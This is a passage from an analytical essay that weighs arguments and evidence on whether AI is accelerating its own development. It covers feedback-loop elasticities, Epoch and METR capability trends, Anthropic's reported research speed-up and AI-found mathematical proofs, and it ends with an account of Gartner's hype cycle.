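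These percentages have the same weakness as other scales without natural units. Chalmers conceded that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore limited the argument to scales that fit people's intuitive sense of intelligence, but people can easily disagree about which scales those are.

### Whether machines can match AI researchers

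The feedback loop requires a machine that is good at AI research, but not one that is better than people at everything. Chalmers pointed out that, more generally, any ability can drive such a loop if having more of it makes one better at creating systems that have it, and he suggested programming as a candidate.

The evidence that AI can speed up its own development is mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models generally beat people on well-defined optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. The same models often fail at complex debugging. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions. Models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic was testing its own product, but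 the result is some evidence against the view that AI can only carry out other people's ideas.

Sceptics had a stronger case a year ago. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argued that no AI system had sustained its own improvement, and that people had conceived every major new design since 2023. That would count against the claim that an intelligence explosion was already under way, but we can infer little from it about what later systems can do.

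El Louadi also presented evidence of diminishing returns. Yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100% and the best models were already close to that limit, so the gains had to shrink however capable the models became.

### Whether better designers keep producing better designers

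Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He suggested that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, but that it made the difference between designing a computer and designing "nothing of importance".

The philosopher David Thorstad raises two objections to this example in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. First, it comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many generations. Second, it wrongly equates intelligence with skill at designing machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they did not design a computer. Both objections are sound, and they leave the thesis with little direct support.

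Thorstad also gives five general reasons to doubt that AI's intelligence will grow explosively. One is that claiming sustained explosive growth requires extraordinary evidence, because the claim is extraordinary. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. The other reasons are that ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, that computers face physical limits, and that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

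He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. Researchers make the easiest discoveries first, which leaves harder ones for even the most capable people who follow. In the 1950s, drug companies won more than forty US approvals per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they won fewer than one. AI researchers would face the same problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject rather than in the people who study it.

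Thorstad's evidence that intelligence lags behind computing power is less convincing. He cites a study in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. But chess and Go ratings use the logarithmic Elo scale, on which exponential improvement looks linear. His point about transistors is stronger. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and hardly anyone would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

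The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and the researcher Tom Davidson replied to such criticisms in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, which makes ambitious assumptions about growth, from a weak version that is easier to defend, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for anyone concerned with AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reaches a similar conclusion. It calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities in dangerous ways.

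Thorstad argues mainly against growth that continues over several orders of magnitude. A short burst of progress could end before ideas became much harder to find, but it would not be the runaway process that Good described.

Defenders of the strong version instead argue that progress can accelerate even as problems get harder. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability takes twice as much research as the one before. If each doubling also triples the amount of research AI can do per month, successive doublings take 12, 8 and about 5 months. If problems get harder at the same rate but each doubling raises the amount of research per month by only half, they take 12, 16 and about 21 months.

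Such calculations often assume that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the amount of research. Critics object that copies of one system share the same ideas and blind spots. Kirk-Giannini has answered that a company could do well by copying its best engineer, since each additional person it hired instead would be less talented, and copies can learn new things. That seems right for work that divides into many separate tasks, but it is less persuasive when a field can't advance without a new idea.

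### When the loop sustains itself

Economists can state the third premise without measuring intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. They focus mainly on algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability.

More efficient algorithms affect further progress through two loops. In the first, existing methods make new ones easier or harder to find. In the second, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds more improvements. Each loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total is the sum of the two strengths. If the total is below one, the growth rate falls toward zero unless people add more researchers or computing power. At exactly one, growth is exponential, and above one,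 the growth rate rises even without those additions. This total is the exponent r in Ord's growth equation, dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is algorithmic efficiency.

The following made-up example holds the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power constant. In every row, 1% more efficiency directly brings 0.2% more new improvements and makes AI 0.5% more capable. The rows differ only in how much a given gain in AI capability speeds up the research.

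| Extra improvements from 1% more capable AI | Loop through AI | Total of both loops | First four doublings of efficiency (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 |
| 1.6% | 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 | 1.0 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2.6% | 0.5 × 2.6 = 1.3 | 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

Good was therefore wrong to write "unquestionably". Progress would still slow down if the total were below one, even if machines did all the AI research. The condition could also be met, and acceleration could begin, while people were still doing part of the research.

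If the pattern in the last row continued, efficiency would become infinite after about 41 months. Ord shows that this is harder to achieve than such models imply, because growth can reach infinity only if the time needed to complete each loop falls rapidly towards zero. A company that always needs at least a month to train a new model, for example, can complete at most twelve loops a year, though its progress could still be faster than exponential.

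The elasticities can also change. If their total is above one, it may produce only a short burst of growth before some part of the loop weakens. The total may also rise from below one as AI learns to do more of the research.

### How strong the loop is now

To apply the condition to real data, Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort eventually yields about 1% more efficiency. Each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must raise research effort 2.7-fold, or about 15% per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

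The actual figure seems to be lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool Claude Code in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop is a little over half as strong as the condition requires. Productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over those 16 points to meet the condition.

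Both numbers are rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, because it comes from a survey in which people judged their own productivity. The survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, not the model whose score they used. On the other hand, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the most recent points have probably helped researchers more than the early ones.

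The 15% threshold is no more certain. Another estimate they cite puts the growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year rather than threefold. Using it in the same calculation lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself. But research effort may have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself is reasonable, but revising one estimate could change it.

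The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the loop is much further from the threshold and would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. With a threshold of 15%, his estimate would mean that the 16-point rise in the index increased total research effort by about 30% to 60%, instead of fourfold.

A gain that small is plausible even if AI has made programming much faster. Suppose coding takes up 30% of researchers' time and becomes four times as fast, while nothing else changes. Total output then rises by only 29%. If coding takes up half their time, output rises by 60%.

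Naam adds that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the current pace, since progress keeps getting harder and already takes exponentially more resources. If so, AI can do more of the research each year without progress visibly speeding up. He still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

### Better AI researchers and more of them

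Standard models of research assume that enough weak researchers can match a few strong ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this has an absurd implication: a company with enough first-year computer-science students could out-research Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research each chip produces on those tasks.

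An intelligence explosion requires both the range of tasks AI can do and its efficiency to improve fast enough. Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers, which can do five of the ten kinds of task in its research, so there are 200 for each kind. If they learn to do the other five kinds but efficiency stays the same, there are only 100 for each. If efficiency improves instead and the same chips can run 2,000, the AI researchers do their tasks faster but soon have to wait for people to finish the other five kinds.

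Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. If AI can do every research task up to a certain length, each doubling of that length lets it take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. If half the work needs people now, 20% will need them after one doubling and 8% after two. This assumes that AI research has the same mix of long and short tasks as METR's tests, and that longer tasks are always harder for AI. But choosing the right experiment might take a person an hour and still be harder to automate than a week of programming.

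The table gives the return on research for each kind of progress. A return above one means that doubling the total research done so far more than doubles the efficiency of AI researchers. For capability, it means that the same doubling more than doubles the amount of research possible before human work becomes the limit.

| | Main estimate | 95% range | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
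| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both at once | – | – | 49% |

Each of the 200,000 simulations drew every uncertain number at random from a range of plausible values. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen. The more robust result is that efficiency is likely to be the limiting factor, because it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

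Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten, and AI companies could narrow that range by releasing data they already have.

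These results are consistent with the finding that the loop is too weak today, since it could be too weak in 2026 and strong enough several years later. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI helps now, when people still do much of the research, while Tadepalli projects where recent trends would lead as the human share of the work shrinks towards zero. However, the simulations leave out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new models, and a shortage for either purpose could prevent an explosion in some simulated cases that show one.

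### Computing power, human judgement and data

Experiments use most of an AI company's research computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If AI systems doing research propose ten times as many experiments, the company cannot run them all with the same number of chips. Better researchers could drop weak ideas before testing them, but nobody knows how far this would make up for a shortage of chips. The one attempt to measure this that Cunningham and colleagues cite was inconclusive.

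Better algorithms may also need bigger computers to be much use. There is evidence that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case, improvements stop helping once a company lacks the computing power to exploit them. But researchers may have concentrated on methods that suit bigger computers because they expected to have them. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at the current scale.

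Revenue from AI could also pay for more chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does work worth $20 or even $200. Revenue on that scale would pay for many more chips, which would make AI better and raise revenue again. This loop could accelerate progress even if the software loop alone is too weak, but it could run only as fast as people can build factories, power stations and data centres. Local opposition is already an obstacle, and led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

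Human judgement may remain a bottleneck, because AI could learn to do most research tasks without learning which projects are worth pursuing. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Tadepalli's model suggests that the loop can keep accelerating while people still do some of the research, if their share of the work shrinks quickly enough. Cutting that share from 10% to 1% raises the maximum speed-up from tenfold to a hundredfold.

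Some gains also have a limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double in speed. AI is likely to be best at making code faster, because it can quickly check whether one program runs faster than another. An early spurt of progress could therefore end when AI has used up these gains and has to invent new kinds of model, which take much longer to test.

Data is the third possible bottleneck. Some researchers think that most of what looks like progress in algorithms comes from better training data. Developers can benefit only once from filtering bad text out of web data. But they also train models on exercises made for the purpose, such as programming problems with automatic checks, and AI can help produce more of these. This approach works well for coding and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers, but less well for medicine or management, where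 getting useful data often means waiting to see what happens to patients or companies.

### Acceleration in only some fields

AI could therefore become ever better at AI research without becoming much better at anything else. Chalmers warned in 2010 that programming ability might rise rapidly without a matching rise in the ability to solve scientific or social problems. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term for tasks that are easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics, than for AI's abilities in general. They add that the acceleration could spread to other abilities if AI made a discovery such as how to learn new skills from far fewer examples.

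Technology in general could also speed up without a self-sustaining loop in AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year because humans do almost all of it. AI's contribution is still small but grows hundreds of times faster. Suppose human effort is 100 units and grows by 4% a year, while AI's is 1 unit and grows tenfold a year. Total effort rises by 13% in the first year, 83% in the second and 434% in the third, even though both growth rates stay the same.

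The number of discoveries grows more slowly than research effort because ideas get harder to find. Even so, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They expect the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller ones in particle physics and drug development, where researchers depend on slow or expensive experiments.

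## Whether AI capabilities have been improving faster

If AI is speeding up its own development, models should be improving faster than they were a few years ago. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon both go back far enough to check this, and both show faster progress since 2024. METR has also found signs of a further speed-up at Anthropic since late 2025.

### How the two measures work

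A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because at first every model scores close to zero and later the best ones all score close to 100%. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the ECI gets around this by linking 41 benchmarks through the models tested on more than one of them. Suppose model A scores 90% on an old test and 20% on a new one, while model B, tested only on the new one, scores 60%. A's scores show how much harder the new test is, so B's score can be placed on the same scale as those of models tested only on the old one.

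Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind this:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise from there. ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a fairly steep slope of 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should therefore score about 25%, and a model at 150 about 72%. Epoch fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to all the known scores at once. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150.

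To measure time horizons, METR pays experienced programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI system try every task six times, and fits a curve of how the system's success rate falls as tasks take humans longer. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and that AI systems usually finish them several times faster than people do. Tasks that take people about the same time also differ a lot in how reliably AI solves them. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

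According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, five points on the index corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. By that conversion, the horizon doubles every ten months if the index gains 6 points a year, and about every four months if it gains 14.

### A faster pace since 2024

Epoch AI first looked for a change of pace in models released up to December 2025. It found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of 90%. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

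A version from September 2026 divides the models by type instead of by date. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering, began with OpenAI's o1 series in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models.

Part of this contrast comes from an unusually slow year before the break. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later the best new model, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 126.5. But the record then rose by 36 points in a little over two years, far more than catching up after one slow year would produce.

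A curve can fit past data closely and still be useless for forecasting, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on scores they had not been fitted to. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted later scores. It then added the next model, refitted the curve, and repeated this up to the present. It judged the curves mainly by their typical error over the six months after each fit.

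The researchers tested several possible trends, including a single straight line, a line with one bend at a date chosen by the software, and a hyperbola. They used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best forecasts.

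This is good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but weaker evidence about the exact shape of the curve. Several other accelerating curves also forecast well on individual measures. The two-line version benefits from hindsight, because a forecaster in mid-2024 could not have known that a new type of model was about to appear.

Two straight lines show a single change of pace, which is different from continuing acceleration. In the made-up example below, three indexes each gain 6 points in the first year and 14 in the second.

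| Points gained in | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | 6 | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| Lasting step up in pace | 6 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Continuing acceleration | 6 | 14 | 22 | 30 |

After two years, nobody could tell the three apart. A jump might come from one unusually large model, while a lasting step might come from a training method that keeps producing gains as developers spend more on it. Self-sustaining acceleration would look like the last row. Epoch AI acknowledges that its original method for detecting accelerations looks for a single break, although real accelerations may be more gradual.

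### Signs of a second speed-up

Estimates of the doubling time for time horizons have been getting shorter. The first row of the table comes from METR's original paper, by Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others (2025). The next two come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025). The last comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026).

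| Period or estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Taken at face value, these figures show acceleration in the strict sense. But the rows use different sets of tasks and partly overlap in time, and long horizons are hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, had a wide 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR later warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update added much longer tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

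The latest ECI scores also suggest a faster pace. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record within days. Epoch's linear trend for reasoning models had predicted about 168 for that week, with a 90% range up to about 174. The best score rose by 12 points in the year to December 2025 and by another 19 in the following eleven months.

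One record at the edge of the expected range is not enough to reject a steady gain of 14 points a year. Three months earlier, in mid-August, the best score was 162.5, two points below the trend line, and a reader might have concluded that progress was slowing. Each score is also uncertain by about three points in either direction.

The best evidence for a second speed-up comes from inside Anthropic. METR staff worked there from August to October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including test results for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the METR staff. The earlier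 period already included the arrival of reasoning models, so this speed-up would be in addition to the one in 2024.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the figure was 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the difference: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

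METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain. It thought other causes had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. METR took no payment for the work, which makes its summary more credible. But readers cannot check its reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

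The data could also reflect a jump at Claude Mythos, which belongs to a larger class of models than Anthropic's earlier Opus series. A larger model can score higher even if research has not sped up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, but that the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a line 1.63 times as steep after it, which also fits well. On that reading, progress has still sped up, but by less than METR's central estimate.

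Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that to double the pace of progress, AI would have to multiply researchers' labour by much more than two. Capability depends on both computing power and algorithms, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments stays fixed, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four- to ninefold.

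Cotra estimates a gain of about tenfold, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold. If gains are now this large, AI's help has grown a lot since the fourfold gain reported in the earlier survey, and the loop may be much closer to sustaining itself. But Cotra's figure assumes that AI has doubled the pace of progress, so it is not evidence of that doubling. The staff's figure does not depend on that assumption, but it is self-reported, like the survey's.

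### Whether reasoning training gave a one-off gain

A less dramatic explanation for the speed-up of 2024 is that reasoning training was only the latest of the successive S-curves that Ge and colleagues described. In that case, progress would slow down again unless another invention took over.

A shift in spending could plausibly speed up progress for a while. Suppose a company starts by spending 0.1% of its training budget on reasoning and increases the amount tenfold every year. If its total budget stays the same, reasoning takes up 1% after one year, 10% after two and all of it after three. After that, spending on reasoning can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The gains would come quickly during those three years, even if nobody had found a way to make progress permanently faster.

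The hypothesis predicts a slowdown, and so far there has not been one. Ge and colleagues put the inflection point of their curve in June 2025, when the best ECI score was 147.5. By November 2026 the record had risen by more than 26 points, or about 19 a year. That is over three times the pace of the best models without reasoning training. Greenblatt observed in August 2025 that large increases in this kind of training had brought somewhat faster progress but no very large jumps, which also suggests that the training is a steady source of gains more than a one-time boost.

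A weaker version of the hypothesis could still be true. The gains from reasoning training may last longer than Ge and colleagues expected, or another improvement may already have taken over. The redacted evidence might help distinguish these possibilities from acceleration caused by AI researchers. Outsiders will have to see whether the pace holds once companies can no longer shift more of their budgets into reasoning.

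### Whether the scales and tests exaggerate

An apparent speed-up in AI progress may come from the scale used to chart it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty barely rose from two-minute tasks to thirty-minute tasks. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than extending it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

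This is a good reason to distrust fast growth in time horizons between two and thirty minutes. But it can't explain the speed-up since early 2025, when the best models already had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Fithian found that above thirty minutes, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of the time humans take, as METR assumes. Correcting the scale would reduce the measured progress before 2025, making the later acceleration look stronger.

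METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are another source of error, since they leave out failed attempts and often average only a few people's times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This is because an error that doubles the estimated length of every task also doubles every horizon, so the growth rate stays the same. The check could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the growth rate.

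METR also replaced part of its task collection in January 2026. METR (2026) combined the new results with its old estimates for early models and got the same long-run doubling time as before, 196 days.

*How to game the METR plot* argues that a steady doubling of the time horizon follows almost automatically from METR's method. If each newly solved task raises the measured horizon by a similar percentage, solving tasks at a steady rate will look like exponential growth. This may help explain why the trend has been so smooth, but a method that always produces the same doubling time cannot explain why the doubling time fell by half.

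The essay's other, stronger objection is that developers train their models on the kinds of task that METR measures. The ECI has the same weakness. Epoch runs some tests itself so that companies cannot publish only their best results, but it concedes that companies can still optimise for particular benchmarks. Given this and the earlier objection that designers build new tests around current models, a steeper line could partly reflect a better match between training and testing.

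WeirdML is useful here because its conditions are less like those that developers train for. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. WeirdML showed no acceleration, as this objection predicts, but only about a year of its results predate reasoning models, so Epoch might have missed a real change. The three measures that did speed up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can mark the answers. There is good evidence of acceleration in that kind of work, but little in other kinds.

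METR's November update included some tasks whose results are harder to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. These results show that AI's judgement lags behind its coding, but a first measurement cannot show how fast that judgement is improving.

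### Shorter horizons in real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these trends with AI's performance inside the companies that build it, measured by the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. For the same models, the task lengths projected from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. The projection for the best model of early September was 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

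Some of the gap arises because METR's human testers are new to each task, while a company's researchers already know their own code. A job that takes an insider ten minutes might take a newcomer an hour. But a difference of more than a hundredfold is hard to explain by familiarity alone. METR has long said that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that AI does worse on messy ones. Naam is right that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do 27 hours of a researcher's job.

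The choice of an 80% success rate also matters a great deal. Naam's essay addresses the objection that some of the tasks researchers give to AI may be impossible. If 15% are impossible, an AI has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% are impossible, no AI can reach 80% at any task length. Results on real work are less discouraging at lower success rates. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours.

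Two OpenAI reports, both called *Research acceleration* (2026), fit this picture of high ability and low reliability. In the September report, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Naam's figures come partly from the November report. An AI can finish some tasks that take days and still fail at more than a fifth of those that take half an hour.

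A short horizon is little evidence about acceleration, because a low figure can still grow faster and faster. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend. If this continues, useful progress has been slower than the benchmarks implied. But four months is a short period, and an 80% horizon would also grow more slowly if a fixed share of the tasks were impossible.

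Another possible reply is that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies. METR found its doubling at Anthropic, but Anthropic has not published comparable data on everyday work. Naam calls this omission irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. Such data would be the best way to settle the disagreement.

### Evidence from outside benchmarks

AI companies' revenue depends on what customers will pay for, so developers cannot raise it by training models to do well on a test. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and the total sped up mainly because Anthropic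 became a larger part of it. Combined revenue can speed up in this way even when each company grows at a steady rate, so these figures are weak evidence that AI is improving faster.

Mathematics provides a harder test, because mathematicians posed its famous problems long before they could have tailored them to AI models. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July, Anthropic's Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, and Terence Tao explained the counterexample on his blog. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, and with it the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

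A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. That month, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson discussed both in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

Nobody knew these answers, so no model could have found them in its training data. The proofs therefore refute the idea that benchmark gains come only from memorised answers or narrow practice for the tests. They are also hard to reconcile with the view that AI's abilities levelled off in 2025.

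These proofs are weaker evidence about whether progress is accelerating. Suppose an AI's ability rises by one unit a month, and five famous problems require abilities of 50, 80, 81, 82 and 83. After solving the first, it needs thirty months to solve the second and then solves one a month. The sudden run of proofs would come from how the problems are spaced. Companies have also had more reason to spend computing power on open problems since the first successes.

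The proofs also come from a field that suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a formal proof without laboratory experiments or trials with patients or customers. AI may bring similar gains to parts of software and theoretical computer science, where checking is nearly as easy, but the proofs provide little evidence about technologies that need slow physical tests.

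## What a hype cycle is and whether technologies follow one

The claim that waves of enthusiasm for AI are getting shorter can only be true if enthusiasm comes in waves. The best-known account of such waves is the hype cycle, a curve that the analyst Jackie Fenn drew in 1995 for Gartner, a technology advisory firm. Gartner has since placed hundreds of new technologies on the curve in yearly charts.

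### Gartner's curve

Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, divide the curve into five phases:

1. Technology trigger: a breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts publicity, usually before anyone has a usable product.
2. Peak of inflated expectations: start-ups sell expensive first products, and the press speculates about how they will change the world.
3. Trough of disillusionment: the products disappoint, the press turns negative, and many suppliers merge or fail.
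4. Slope of enlightenment: better products appear, and companies learn what the technology is good for. At the start of this phase, often far fewer than 5% of potential customers use it.
5. Plateau of productivity: mainstream adoption begins, at about 30% of potential customers.

The hype cycle curve is the sum of two curves, one for expectations and one for maturity. Expectations rise and fall early, driven mostly by the media. Maturity follows an S-curve that rises later, as products improve and customers adopt them. The table illustrates this with made-up scores.

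| Year | Hype | Maturity | Total | Total if maturity counts four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 60 | 5 | 65 | 80 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80 |
| 6 | 10 | 25 | 35 | 110 |
| 8 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| 10 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 240 |

The simple sum of the hype and maturity curves peaks in year 2, reaches a trough in year 6 and then recovers. But hype and maturity have no common unit, so whoever adds them has to choose how much weight to give each. If maturity gets four times as much weight, the same technology never has a trough. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) notes that the literature explains only sketchily how the two curves interact.

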